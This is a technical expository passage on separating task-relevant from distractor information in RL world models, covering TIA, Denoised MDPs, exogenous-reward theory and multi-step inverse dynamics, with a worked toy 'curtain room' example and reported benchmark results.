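Each model is a recurrent world model like Dreamer's, with its own encoder, transition model and decoder. The decoders produce two images, $\hat o^+$ and $\hat o^-$, and each also outputs an extra array from which a small network computes a mask $M$. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and it mixes the two images:

$$\hat o_t=M_t\odot\hat o_t^+ +(1-M_t)\odot\hat o_t^-$$

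The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is close to 1, the pixel comes from the task model. The two models then maximise separate objectives that share one term:

$$\mathcal J_T=\mathbb E\sum_t\big[\mathcal J_{Oj}^t+\mathcal J_R^t+\mathcal J_D^t\big]$$

$$\mathcal J_S=\mathbb E\sum_t\big[\mathcal J_{Oj}^t+\mathcal J_{Os}^t+\mathcal J_{Radv}^t+\mathcal J_{Ds}^t\big]$$

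| Term | Definition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal J_{Oj}$ | $\ln q(o_t\mid s_t^+,s_t^-)$ | An accurate joint reconstruction |
| $\mathcal J_R$ | $\ln q(r_t\mid s_t^+)$ | Reward prediction from the task block |
| $\mathcal J_D$ | $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ between encoder and transition model for $s^+$ | A predictable task block |
| $\mathcal J_{Os}$ | $\lambda_{Os}\ln q(o_t\mid s_t^-)$ | Reconstruction of the whole image from the distractor block alone |
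| $\mathcal J_{Radv}$ | $-\lambda_{Radv}\max_q\ln q(r_t\mid s_t^-)$ | A distractor block from which even the best predictor cannot recover reward |
| $\mathcal J_{Ds}$ | $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ between encoder and transition model for $s^-$ | A predictable distractor block |

The term $\mathcal J_{Radv}$ is adversarial. At each training step, a small network first takes several updates to improve its reward predictions from $s^-$. The distractor model then changes its latent state to make those predictions worse. Over many rounds, this should remove from $s^-$ the information the network used to predict reward.

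Without $\mathcal J_{Os}$, the distractor model could satisfy its objective by learning nothing, because an empty latent state cannot predict reward and the task model can reconstruct the whole image by itself. TIA would then be an ordinary Dreamer agent with an unused second model. Fu and colleagues therefore added $\mathcal J_{Os}$, which trains another decoder to reconstruct the full image from $s^-$ alone. This pushes the distractor model to store as much as it can, including the agent's own body, with only the adversarial term limiting what it stores.

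The two weights have to balance these pressures. If the distractor model takes over the reconstruction, the task model no longer tracks the agent's body and the policy acts almost at random. Its rewards are then practically random too, so the adversarial term gets no useful signal and training does not recover. If the task model takes over, the result performs like a smaller Dreamer. Fu and colleagues set $\lambda_{Radv}$ to 20,000 or 30,000 on control tasks, to match the size of the reconstruction terms, and varied $\lambda_{Os}$ between 0.25 and 2.5 depending on the task. They suggest starting with a large $\lambda_{Radv}$ and raising $\lambda_{Os}$ slowly, because early rewards are sparse and noisy.

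The training objective explicitly penalizes reward information in the distractor block but has no matching penalty for background information in the task block. Only the KL term and the task model's limited size discourage the task model from storing what the distractor model already reconstructs.

Later papers mostly object to the extra modeling and computation TIA requires. *TaskSense* calls TIA effective but says the second world model adds complexity and training overhead. *CF-JEPA* (2026) points out that TIA still spends capacity on reconstructing pixels, and *Dueling World Models* (2026) more broadly criticizes methods that need an extra loss, decoder or assumption to separate distractors. Most of this overhead is confined to training, because the task model has its own encoder and the finished agent can act without the distractor model.

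### Results in 2021

Fu and colleagues first tested TIA on ManyWorld, an environment they built to control the amount of distraction. The agent has to move a blue block to a goal marked by a translucent red sphere, among similar-looking blocks. The blocks can hide one another but cannot collide. With one distractor block, TIA and Dreamer did about equally well, with returns of 246.1 and 242.9. With two, TIA stayed at 245.8 and Dreamer fell to 217.4. Dreamer's reconstructions often confused a yellow distractor with the blue block, while TIA's task model showed only the blue block and the goal.

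The second test used the DeepMind Control Suite with grey-scale driving videos in the background. TIA's two models together had about 10 million parameters, as many as Dreamer's single model. The other baselines were DBC, DeepMDP and Dreamer-Inverse, a version of Dreamer that predicts the agent's action from successive latent states instead of reconstructing images. Fu and colleagues ran TIA and both Dreamer versions with five seeds each and took the ten-seed results for DBC and DeepMDP from the earlier DBC paper. TIA beat every baseline on the three main tasks. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations for TIA and Dreamer with video and white noise backgrounds.

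| Task | Dreamer, video | TIA, video | Dreamer, noise | TIA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 ± 162 | 596 ± 234 | 770 ± 205 | 745 ± 76 |
| Walker Run | 520 ± 84 | 625 ± 65 | 738 ± 27 | 697 ± 44 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 ± 97 | 557 ± 168 | 755 ± 67 | 734 ± 163 |

TIA had no advantage when the background was white noise. This fits the earlier explanation that Dreamer stores little of a background it cannot compress, so a distractor model has little to remove from Dreamer's latent state.

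The differences with video backgrounds are large, but the evidence for them is weaker than the averages suggest. A two-tailed test gave p = 0.014 for Hopper, 0.052 for Walker and 0.061 for Cheetah. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the videos. They used 737 videos for only about 1,000 episodes, so new backgrounds kept appearing. When they repeated Cheetah Run with 16 videos, the returns varied much less and TIA's were clearly higher.

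TIA helped on some, but not all, of the ten control tasks tested. On Walker Stand and Walker Walk, the distractor videos had only slightly reduced Dreamer's performance to begin with. Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch, where small objects matter, remained very hard for both agents.

Both TIA and Dreamer agents trained with driving videos in the background kept their returns when the background changed to videos of people walking dogs, so this result is not evidence that TIA's partition helps with unfamiliar backgrounds. TIA agents trained with white noise did badly on the dog-walking videos, and their return on Cheetah Run fell from 734 to 310.

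Fu and colleagues had added the distractors in these tests themselves, so they also tried six Atari games, whose screens already contain much irrelevant detail. They chose games on which agents with world models had done much worse than humans or agents without world models. After 100 million steps, TIA substantially outperformed DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer. On Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge, it matched or beat DQN and Rainbow, two agents without world models that had trained for 200 million steps. Unlike in the earlier tests, TIA was larger than the Dreamer agent it was compared with. Its task model had 20 million parameters, the same as DreamerV2, and its distractor model added 12 million.

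Fu and colleagues also checked whether the distractor block still contained information about reward. The network that predicted reward from $s^-$ did about as badly as guessing the average reward, while the task model's predictions were nearly as good as the loss allows. They conclude that the distractor features are independent of reward. A weaker conclusion is safer, because the distractor model was trained specifically to make this kind of predictor fail. Training a new probe after the latent state had stopped changing would be a stricter test.

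### The bird and the curtain

In version A of the curtain room, the bird predicts reward under random actions only because opening the curtain tends to scare it away. In causal notation, $do(b=0)$ means setting the bird to absent without changing anything else:

$$\mathbb E[r\mid b=0]=1.5,\qquad \mathbb E[r\mid do(b=0)]=1$$

Removing the bird by hand leaves the average reward at 1, because the curtain is still open only half the time. The two averages differ because the bird is correlated with the reward but not relevant to it. Setting a reward-relevant variable by hand, such as the curtain, does change the reward.

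*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term policy confounding for misleading associations that arise from the agent's own behaviour. A policy confounds a representation if observing the representation's variables leads to different predictions of reward, or of what happens next, than setting them would. *Breaking Habits* (2025) defines the term with the same comparison.

TIA cannot make this comparison because it learns from recorded observations and rewards. The third assumption excludes the bird from the distractor block because the bird carries 0.305 bits of information about reward. Putting it there would satisfy the other three assumptions, since the bird contributes to the image, the curtain and weather determine the reward without it, and its next value depends only on the action. The task model therefore has to account for the bird, even though bisimulation would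 drop it.

If the data come from a policy that always opens the curtain, this association vanishes and the bird may move to the distractor block. What the third assumption allows in that block therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward:

| Version and policy | Correlated with reward | Allowed in the distractor block |
|---|---|---|
| A, random actions | Curtain, weather, bird | Plane |
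| A, always open | Weather | Bird, plane |
| B, random actions | Curtain, weather, bird | Plane |
| B, always close | Nothing | Weather, plane |

The second row omits the curtain, and the fourth omits the curtain and bird, because these objects don't change under those policies. The decoders can draw a constant object without storing it in either block. The task block in the second row could therefore contain only the weather, although an optimal agent in version A doesn't need to know the weather.

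The fourth row is worse for the agent, because the optimal policy in version B depends on the weather. An on-policy bisimulation metric would lose information about the weather in the same situation. TIA would still encode it, but possibly in a block that the policy doesn't take as input.

Training produces a mixture of these cases, because the policy changes and agents keep exploring. The adversarial term is also a rough substitute for mutual information. Its predictor outputs a Gaussian with a variance of 1, so the term measures only how much the distractor block reduces the squared error in predicted reward. With random actions in version A, knowing the bird lowers the predictor's loss, which is half the squared error, by 0.083 per step. At Cheetah Run's weight of 20,000, storing the bird in the distractor block would add a penalty of about 1,670 per step. If the agent opens the curtain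 95% of the time, the penalty drops to about 79.

The benefit of storing the bird comes from the extra decoder. If the bird covers 1% of a 64 by 64 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, drawing it correctly can improve $\mathcal J_{Os}$ by up to 92 at the Cheetah Run setting, $\lambda_{Os}=1.5$. With random actions in version A, the penalty is much larger than this gain. With the 95% policy, the penalty and the gain are similar in size, and the bird could end up in either block.

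In version B, the bird could be stored despite the penalty, even with random actions. It carries 0.61 bits of information about reward, twice as much as in version A, because when it is absent the curtain must be open and the reward is either 0.6 or −0.4. But those two values nearly cancel, so the average reward is 0.1 without the bird and about 0.02 with it, and the penalty for storing it is only about 17. The adversarial term would therefore allow a clear violation of the third assumption.

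Letting the distractor block hold whatever adds no information about reward once the task block is known would avoid the problem with the bird. The bird meets this criterion because it doesn't improve a prediction of reward made from the curtain and the weather. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) follows TIA and other earlier work in assuming that reward depends only on the task-relevant part of the state, and that this part evolves on its own. Both assumptions are compatible with treating the bird as irrelevant.

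Conditioning on the task block would not help if a variable that matters looks irrelevant in the data. In an example from Suau and colleagues, an agent in a T-shaped maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. Once the agent takes a different path for each colour, its location reveals which goal is correct, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed trained agents from one path to the other, performance dropped. Under the optimal policy, the agent always reaches the correct goal, so the signal's colour is uncorrelated with reward. TIA's third assumption would therefore allow the colour in the distractor block, even though it still determines which goal gives the reward.

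### Where TIA's partition failed

Wang and colleagues tested TIA with other kinds of distractors and examined what each of its two models reconstructed. Some of the failures they found come from the mask and others from the reward criterion.

Camera jitter is a problem for the mask. In this version of Cheetah Run, the picture drifts along a smooth random path, so the cheetah and background move together. The camera's position is uncorrelated with reward, so by the reward criterion it could go in the distractor block. But the mask can only choose or blend pixels from two finished images and can't shift the cheetah. Both models therefore have to encode the camera's position, the task model to draw the cheetah in the right place and the distractor model to do the same for the background. The clips on Wang and colleagues' project page show that TIA's task model did keep the camera movement.

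TIA fails on Reacher Easy because of its reward criterion. In this task, a jointed arm has to reach a ball at a random location. With video in the background, TIA's distractor model captured the arm and its task model captured the background. Wang and colleagues explain that keeping the distractor block independent of reward does not stop it from storing the agent. The reward depends on the distance between arm and ball, so it is hard to predict from the arm's position alone. In a simplified version, the arm and ball are each on the left or right with equal probability, and there is a reward when they are on the same side. Knowing only where the arm is leaves the chance of reward at one half, so the third assumption would allow the arm in the distractor block.

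The second assumption rules this out, because the task block then can't determine the reward. In training, however, only the task model's reward prediction enforces that assumption, and the reward is a single number per step, compared with thousands of pixel values. The failure isn't inevitable, since Fu and colleagues reported that TIA narrowed the gap that video backgrounds caused on the same task.

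In Wang and colleagues' Walker Walk example, a background patch disturbed the reward sensor, and TIA identified no distractors. TIA has to keep the patch in the task block because the patch affects the measured reward, even though the agent cannot control it. Other parts of the same video may help predict the patch's brightness, so TIA may keep them as well.

On RoboDesk, the robot desk with the television, the distractor model captured nothing. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is TIA's limited ability to model different kinds of noise, but they did not test the possible causes separately. The scene conflicts with TIA's design in several ways:

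- The shaking camera and flickering lights affect the arm's pixels as well as the background, so a mask cannot separate them.
- The television programme is reward-relevant, so the reward criterion keeps it in the task block. It also shares its pixels with the green hue that the agent controls.
- The loose blocks move when the arm pushes them, which violates the assumption that the two blocks of the latent state evolve separately.

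Unstable training may also have contributed. In the control suite, Wang and colleagues saw some TIA runs collapse, with reward dropping sharply. In many of these runs, the adversarial loss spiked and the distractor block became unused at the same moment as the collapse. A few runs collapsed without a spike. Wang and colleagues suspect that TIA could not represent the type of noise in those runs, so it fit the data better by abandoning the distractor block.

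## Denoised MDPs: keeping what is controllable and reward-relevant

TIA had to keep the television programme in its task block because the programme affects reward. But the robot can't change the programme, so it may not need to know what is on to choose the best action. Denoised MDPs, the method of Wang and colleagues, discards this kind of information as well. Whether that is safe depends on how exogenous and controllable variables combine in the reward, and an earlier theorem partly answers when it is.

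### Rewards the agent cannot influence

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state of an MDP into exogenous variables and all the others. With $y$ for the exogenous variables, $x$ for the others and a prime for the next value, the division is valid if

$$P(x',y'\mid x,y,a)=P(y'\mid y)\,P(x'\mid x,y,a)$$

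The exogenous variables evolve on their own, but they may influence $x$. The reward is the sum of an exogenous part, with expected value $r_{exo}(y)$, and an endogenous part, with expected value $r_{end}(x,y,a)$. Let $V(x,y;h)$ be the best expected return over the next $h$ steps. The theorem splits it into two sums:

$$V(x,y;h)=V_{exo}(y;h)+V_{end}(x,y;h)$$

The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, only the endogenous reward depends on the action, so

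$$V(x,y;1)=r_{exo}(y)+\max_a r_{end}(x,y,a)$$

Now suppose the split holds with $h-1$ steps left. Then

$$V(x,y;h)=r_{exo}(y)+\max_a\Big\{r_{end}(x,y,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_{exo}(y';h-1)+V_{end}(x',y';h-1)\big]\Big\}$$

The next exogenous state $y'$ depends only on $y$, so the expected value of $V_{exo}(y';h-1)$ is the same for every action and can be taken outside the maximum. Together with $r_{exo}(y)$, it forms $V_{exo}(y;h)$, and the maximum over the remaining terms is $V_{end}(x,y;h)$. Since no policy can change $V_{exo}$, any policy that maximises the endogenous sum also maximises the total.

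The theorem lets an agent ignore the exogenous reward, but the agent may still need the exogenous variables. $V_{end}$ depends on $y$ because $y$ can influence $x$ or the endogenous reward. In version A of the curtain room, the weather's point is exogenous reward and the curtain's point is endogenous, so the agent can ignore the weather altogether. In version B, the term $cw$ is part of the endogenous reward because it involves the curtain, so the agent still needs to know the weather.

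Removing the exogenous reward can make learning faster because it removes noise from the returns. Dietterich and colleagues consider an agent that estimates the value of a fixed policy by averaging the returns of repeated trials. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of trials that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of the return. If $G_{exo}$ and $G_{end}$ are the two parts of the return, removing the exogenous part lowers this number if and only if

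$$\mathrm{Var}[G_{exo}]>-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[G_{exo},G_{end}]$$

The condition fails when the two parts tend to move in opposite directions strongly enough, because the exogenous reward then cancels some of the noise in the endogenous reward. In version A with random actions, the covariance is zero. Over a long trial with $\gamma=0.99$, the variance of the return is about 115 with the weather's reward and 12 without it, so the agent would need roughly a ninth as many trials without it.

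The main experiment used data from a mobile phone network. The agent sets the signal strength threshold at which a user can switch to another frequency band, and its reward falls as the percentage of users with low bandwidth rises. That percentage depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which the agent can't control. Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Agents that learned from the endogenous reward converged after 165 steps. By then, an agent that learned from the full reward had achieved 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to achieve the rest.

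The agents were not told which variables were exogenous, so the researchers' algorithms searched for linear combinations of state variables for which knowing the action and the rest of the state did not help predict the next value. A linear regression then predicted reward from these combinations, and the agents trained on the actual reward minus this prediction. In version B with random actions, this difference would be $(c-0.5)(w-0.4)$, which still depends on the weather. That would not have been a problem for these agents, because they all observed the entire state.

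The researchers also built a test in which the covariance condition failed. As the theory predicts, an agent trained on the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. Agents trained on the estimated endogenous reward learned as quickly as the full-reward agent, because the algorithms had found exogenous state that the researchers had not noticed.

### The two structures

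Wang and colleagues want the policy to ignore the exogenous variables themselves, so their conditions are stricter. Their method fits a world model whose latent state has either two blocks, $x$ and $y$, or three, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

| Block | Its next value depends on | Effect on reward | Input to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Previous $x$ and the action | Contributes $r_x$ | Yes |
| $y$ | Previous $y$ | Contributes $r_y$, which is added to $r_x$ | No |
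| $z$ | Previous $z$, the new $x$ and $y$, and the action | None | No |

All the blocks help to reconstruct the image. Unlike in the theorem, $y$ cannot influence $x$ or the reward $r_x$, so the endogenous value depends on $x$ alone, and a policy that reads only $x$ can be optimal. The block $z$ can depend on everything, but it influences only itself and the image.

The block $x$ can also hold variables that the agent does not control. Its transition model receives the action but does not have to use it for every variable. If the wind pushes a boat, the wind has to be in $x$, because nothing outside $x$ can influence the boat.

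### Many splits fit the same data

Wang and colleagues point out that these structures allow many ways to split the same dynamics and rewards. In the extreme case, $x$ contains the whole state and the other blocks are empty. This split predicts images and rewards as well as any other valid split, but it doesn't remove any information from the state.

The curtain room has several valid splits even if each variable must stay whole within one block. In version A with the three-part structure, the curtain must be in $x$, the weather can be in $x$ or $y$, the bird in $x$ or $z$, and the plane in any of the three blocks, which makes twelve splits. All twelve make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right.

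Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest $x$, meaning the one with the least information about the observations once the actions are known. They find it by minimising the conditional mutual information $I(x;o\mid a)$ over whole sequences. They choose the smallest $x$ because they want to discard as much as possible, not because the data require it.

The smallest $x$ can still be larger than the agent needs. Wang and colleagues give the example of an independent process that influences both a signal and a noise process. In their three-part structure, all three processes have to go in $x$ to account for the dependencies, although the signal and the shared influence would be enough for control. They leave finer structures to future work.

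### The loss and its weights

The training loss starts from Dreamer's objective with the sign reversed, so training now minimises it. It has one KL term per block:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{recon}+\mathrm{KL}_x+\mathrm{KL}_y+\mathrm{KL}_z$$

The term $\mathcal L_{recon}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the images and rewards given all the blocks. Each KL term compares the encoder's output for a block with its transition model's prediction, which for $x$ uses only the previous $x$ and the action. With the best possible transition model, $\mathrm{KL}_x$ equals $I(x;o\mid a)$, the quantity that the method is meant to minimise. Penalising that information with a weight $\lambda$ therefore only means counting $\mathrm{KL}_x$ more heavily:

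$$\mathcal L_{recon}+(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}_x+\mathrm{KL}_y+\mathrm{KL}_z$$

In this form, a large $\lambda$ often required a new learning rate. Wang and colleagues obtained more stable training with a rescaled version:

$$\mathcal L_{recon}+\alpha\big(\mathrm{KL}_x+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_z\big),\qquad 0<\beta\le 1$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of all the KL terms relative to reconstruction. Wang and colleagues scale it roughly with the number of values in an image, using $\alpha=1$ for the control suite and $\alpha=2$ for the robot desk, which has larger images. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes information in $y$ and $z$ relative to information in $x$. At $\beta=1$ the penalties are equal, so the loss does not favor a smaller $x$. At $\beta=0.25$, the loss penalizes a nat of unpredictable information four times as much in $x$ as in $y$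 or $z$.

The penalty does not apply to information in $x$ that the action and the previous $x$ already determine. A lamp that the agent switches on and off would add nothing to the penalty if it were represented in $x$, even if it had no effect on reward. The penalty would therefore not favor moving the lamp to $z$.

As in the original Dreamer, the implementation ignores $\mathrm{KL}_x$ during training when it is below 3 nats. $\mathrm{KL}_y$ and $\mathrm{KL}_z$ have no threshold. Wang and colleagues also tried applying the threshold only to the ordinary model-fitting part of $\mathrm{KL}_x$ and found that this also worked, but their published results use the simpler rule.

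Training cycles through collecting experience, fitting the model and improving the policy. The policy learns only from $x$ and the predicted reward $r_x$, so fluctuations in $r_y$ do not affect it. It can learn through imagined rollouts, as in Dreamer, or with SAC on the latent states. The encoder that computes $x$ also receives the previous $y$ and $z$, so information about distractors could still leak into $x$.

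### The curtain room

If every variable stays whole and the model has to fit the room exactly, the smallest $x$ contains these variables:

| | Two-part structure | Three-part structure |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: $r=c+w$ | Curtain, bird | Curtain |
| Version B: $r=cw-0.4c$ | Curtain, weather, bird | Curtain, weather |

In version A, the weather adds its own point to the reward, so it can go in $y$. Both bisimulation and TIA with random actions keep the weather in this version, although the agent does not need it. The bird depends on the action, and the transition model for $y$ does not receive the action, so the two-part structure keeps the bird in $x$. The three-part structure can move it to $z$.

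In version B, the weather has to be in $x$, even though the agent cannot control it. If it were outside $x$, opening the curtain would change $r_x + r_y$ by the same amount in any weather, for any choice of $r_x$ and $r_y$. But opening the curtain adds 0.6 to the reward in sun and subtracts 0.4 under cloud.

The bird's place in the two-part structure depends on the condition that variables stay whole. A neural network can store in $y$ a random draw that decides whether the bird would stay if the curtain opened, instead of storing "the bird is present". This draw does not depend on the action, so it satisfies the conditions for $y$. The decoder can then use the curtain in $x$ and the draw in $y$ to infer that the bird is present unless the curtain is open and the draw has it leave.

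This model fits version A exactly with only the curtain in $x$. With random actions, storing the bird in $x$ takes an average of 0.25 nats per step. Storing the draw takes the same 0.25 nats, but the loss multiplies them by $\beta$, so for any $\beta$ below 1 the loss is lower when the model stores the draw. This helps the policy because it no longer receives the bird. However, the model recovers the true factors poorly, because no single block contains the bird.

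### Does the method discard what the agent needs?

Wang and colleagues define useful information as information that is both controllable and reward-relevant. This definition excludes the weather in version B, the only variable that the optimal policy depends on. However, an exact fit of a Denoised MDP puts the weather in $x$, so the method keeps a variable that the definition excludes. IFactor gives uncontrollable, reward-relevant variables their own block.

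Reacher Easy, one of Wang and colleagues' own tasks, contains a variable of this kind. The agent cannot move the ball, and the reward depends on the distance between the arm and the ball, which is not a sum of one term for each. Examples on their project page show that, with video in the background, $x$ captured both the arm and the ball. TIA had put the arm in its distractor block on this task.

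But the ball is an easy case. It stays in one place for a whole episode, so after the first few images the model can predict it perfectly, and keeping it adds almost nothing to $\mathrm{KL}_x$. The weather keeps changing, and encoding each change takes more information, which increases $\mathrm{KL}_x$.

In version B with random actions, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.25$ and a reward model with a variance of 1, the weather carries 0.33 nats of new information per step, so moving it from $x$ to $y$ lowers the loss by $0.75\times0.33=0.24$ per step. The reward predictions then become less accurate, because the model can only add a term for the curtain to a term for the weather. The best such sum is always wrong by 0.25, which raises the loss by half the squared error, or 0.03. The reduction is about eight times the increase, so the loss is lower with the weather in $y$. Without the weather, the policy's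 reward is at most 0.10 per step instead of 0.25.

A guarantee that assumes an exact fit therefore no longer holds once the model can trade accuracy for a smaller $x$. The outcome also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by three would not change which policy is best, but it would multiply the squared error by nine. The penalty for moving the weather to $y$ would rise to 0.28, more than the saving of 0.24, so the weather would stay in $x$.

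These figures leave out the 3-nat threshold, which would let the model keep all four variables of the curtain room in $x$ without penalty. In a more complex scene, $\mathrm{KL}_x$ can exceed the threshold, and then the trade-off applies.

A Denoised MDP can also drop the weather from $x$ if the agent always does the same thing with the curtain in the training data. If the agent in version B always closes it, the reward is always 0, so a model with the weather in $y$ fits perfectly, and the penalty favours removing the weather from $x$. TIA and on-policy bisimulation can also lose the weather under this policy. Always opening the curtain would have the same effect on Denoised MDPs, because the reward is then $w-0.4$, which the model can assign entirely to $y$.

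The objection therefore holds for some combinations of data and weights, but the structures do not force the model to discard an uncontrollable variable that matters. A designer who knows of such a variable could check whether $x$ still contains it, or set $\beta$ closer to 1.

### Results on the robot desk

All the main experiments use the two-part structure. Wang and colleagues report that the three-part version sometimes performed worse and trained more slowly, taking 26 hours instead of 23 on one control task. They suspect that the additional components make it harder to train. The experiments therefore mainly test the removal of uncontrollable information, since the two-part structure has no separate block for things that the agent controls but that do not affect reward.

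Among their environments, only the robot desk contains such things, including the loose blocks. To see what each part of the latent state had captured, the researchers decoded video from one part while holding the other constant. In the video for $x$, only the arm, the green button and its light, and the television's green hue changed. The video for $y$ showed the other changes, including the television programme, the flickering lights and the camera's movement.

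The two-part structure gives no reason to expect the loose blocks to leave $x$, even though this looks like a complete separation. The blocks move when the arm pushes them, and the transition model for $y$ cannot predict that movement from its own past. The videos came from a policy trained to press the button, with random disturbances added to its actions, so the arm may rarely have touched the loose blocks. If so, the videos are weak evidence of where the model would store the blocks' movement.

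Unlike TIA, whose mask could not shift the picture, Denoised MDPs have a single decoder that receives both $x$ and $y$. It can therefore draw the arm from its position in $x$ and shift the whole picture according to the camera position in $y$.

Policies trained through imagined rollouts in the Denoised MDP generally got more reward on the robot desk than those of the other methods. SAC failed to learn there even when it received the robot's physical state instead of images, which the researchers attribute to the noise the television added to the reward. They could use SAC as a reference only after replacing the reward with one that ignored the television programme. The failure fits the claim that exogenous reward slows learning, although SAC also lacked any information about the programme.

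Wang and colleagues also tested whether the learned encoder was useful beyond control. They attached a small network to each pretrained encoder and trained both to predict the arm's joint positions (nine numbers) from an image. The training sets ranged from 5,000 to 150,000 images, with equal shares from five policies of different quality. The Denoised MDP encoder had the lowest error among the directly comparable methods across a wide range of training set sizes. Those methods included Dreamer, TIA and an encoder trained only to tell images apart. The Denoised MDP encoder also learned faster and overfitted less on small training sets.

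The other agents use stacks of three frames, so the researchers compared them separately by running the Denoised MDP encoder on each frame and joining the outputs. The encoder beat CURL, which learns to match randomly cropped copies of the same image, and DBC. It did not beat PI-SAC, which learns features useful for predicting the future.

The joint-position test is evidence that the encoder is a good starting point for a task about the arm. It is weaker evidence about what $x$ contains, because training on the new task changed the encoder. A probe on a frozen $x$ would have tested this more directly.

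### Results in the control suite

The control suite experiments cover Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy, each in four variants. One has no distractors, one has a video background, one has a video background and a disturbed reward sensor, and one has a video background and a shaking camera. Each method had one million environment steps and five runs per setting. Dreamer, TIA and the Denoised MDP had nearly the same number of parameters, about 7.5 million.

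With video in the background, the Denoised MDP averaged a return of 598, TIA 407 and Dreamer 228 when all three trained their policies through imagined rollouts. SAC with access to the physical state reached about 800 on Cheetah Run, 980 on Walker Walk and 960 on Reacher Easy, an average of 913. The Denoised MDP therefore considerably reduced the damage from distractors but did not eliminate it.

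The shaking camera was much harder. The Denoised MDP averaged 254, while CURL, which does not partition its latent state this way, reached 390. Wang and colleagues suggest that CURL's random cropping may help because it teaches the encoder to tolerate shifts of the whole picture. In their example of Cheetah Run with a shaking camera, the Denoised MDP's partition looked right, with only the robot's position in $x$ and the camera and background in $y$, so a good-looking partition evidently did not ensure good control in this setting.

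The disturbed sensor comes closest to testing the assumption that reward is additive. The reward is a mostly piecewise linear function of the sensor reading, so the background patch that disturbs the sensor adds a fixed amount only while the reading stays within one linear range. Wang and colleagues consider the additive model good enough in most cases, provided the readings are not too extreme. The test shows that the method can handle reward noise that is only approximately additive, but the patch never gives the agent a reason to move differently, as the weather does in version B.

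The choice of $\beta$ may have contributed to the method's lead. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in the variants without distractors and tuned it between 0.125 and 0.5 for each combination of task, noisy variant and policy-training method. For TIA, they used the values that Fu and colleagues had recommended for each task. Wang and colleagues report that several values of $\beta$ usually worked well and that small changes often had little effect on the results. TIA took about 1.5 times as long to train as Denoised MDP because of its adversarial loss.

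*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which proposes a competing agent, describes Denoised MDPs as separating relevant from irrelevant components, but reports that the method has higher variance and performs only moderately well with distractors.

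## Separating by controllability alone

Bisimulation, TIA and Denoised MDPs all use reward to decide what belongs in the latent state. An agent using them has little to learn from until it finds some reward, and a latent state built for one task may not suit another. Other methods separate the latent state without reward, based only on what the agent can control, which they can learn from recorded observations and actions.

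### Predicting the action between two observations

Most of these methods rely on inverse dynamics. Instead of predicting the next state, an inverse model receives two successive observations and predicts the action the agent took between them. With $f$ for the encoder, the loss is

$$-\ln q\big(a_t\mid f(o_t),f(o_{t+1})\big)$$

An encoder that minimises this loss has to keep the position of a robot's arm, because the arm's movement reveals the motor command. Storing the position of a passing car doesn't reduce the loss, because the car moves the same way whatever the robot does. Since there is no decoder, the number of pixels the car covers makes no difference.

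However, the encoder can lose part of the controllable state. The model receives the agent's starting state as input, so it only has to distinguish next states that can follow the same starting state. Two states with no common predecessor can share a code without raising the loss.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with six positions in a ring, where the agent can step forwards or backwards. Suppose the encoder gives opposite positions the same code, so that 1 and 4 become A, 2 and 5 become B, and 3 and 6 become C. Every move from A to B is a step forwards, every move from A to C is a step backwards, and the other pairs work the same way. The model predicts every action perfectly, but its latent state doesn't show which side of the ring the agent is on.

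A multi-step inverse model predicts the first action from the current observation and the one $k$ steps later. To see how this can help, suppose the agent in the ring can also wait. Three codes are still enough to predict single steps. But in two steps, the agent can get from position 1 to position 2 by waiting once and stepping forwards once, or to position 5 by stepping backwards twice. The first action is therefore always "backwards" when the agent ends at 5, but never when it ends at 2. Both positions have code B, so the model can't tell these cases apart until the encoder separates them.

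### A guarantee for exploration

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their example is an agent that walks past a pond, where the ducks move on their own and have no effect on the walk. They call such a setting an exogenous block MDP. Its state has a controllable part $s$ and an exogenous part $e$, which start independently and then evolve separately:

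$$P(s',e'\mid s,e,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,P(e'\mid e)$$

Each observation must also contain enough information to determine both parts. The exogenous part can be arbitrarily large, but it must not influence the controllable part. Dietterich and colleagues allowed that influence in their theorem on exogenous rewards.

The algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), builds a set of paths, which are fixed sequences of actions. For each time step, it does the following:

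1. It extends every path in the current set by each possible action.
2. It runs randomly chosen extended paths and records the final observation of each run.
3. It trains a classifier to guess from this observation which path the agent followed.
4. If the classifier gives two paths almost the same probability across the observations, PPE concludes that they lead to the same controllable state and deletes one.

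The agent follows each path without reacting to what it sees, so the ducks carry no information about which path it took. Separating observations that differ only in the ducks therefore doesn't help the classifier identify the path. The classifier must still separate different controllable states, because different paths lead to them. A path includes all the earlier actions, so states with different predecessors no longer share a code.

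The guarantee assumes that the controllable part is nearly deterministic and that the classifier can represent the ideal predictions. PPE then finds paths that reach every controllable state almost as reliably as possible. With $S$ controllable states, $A$ actions and $H$ time steps, it keeps at most $S$ paths per time step and needs a number of episodes proportional to $S^2A^2H$, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of episodes doesn't directly depend on the number of exogenous states or the size of the image.

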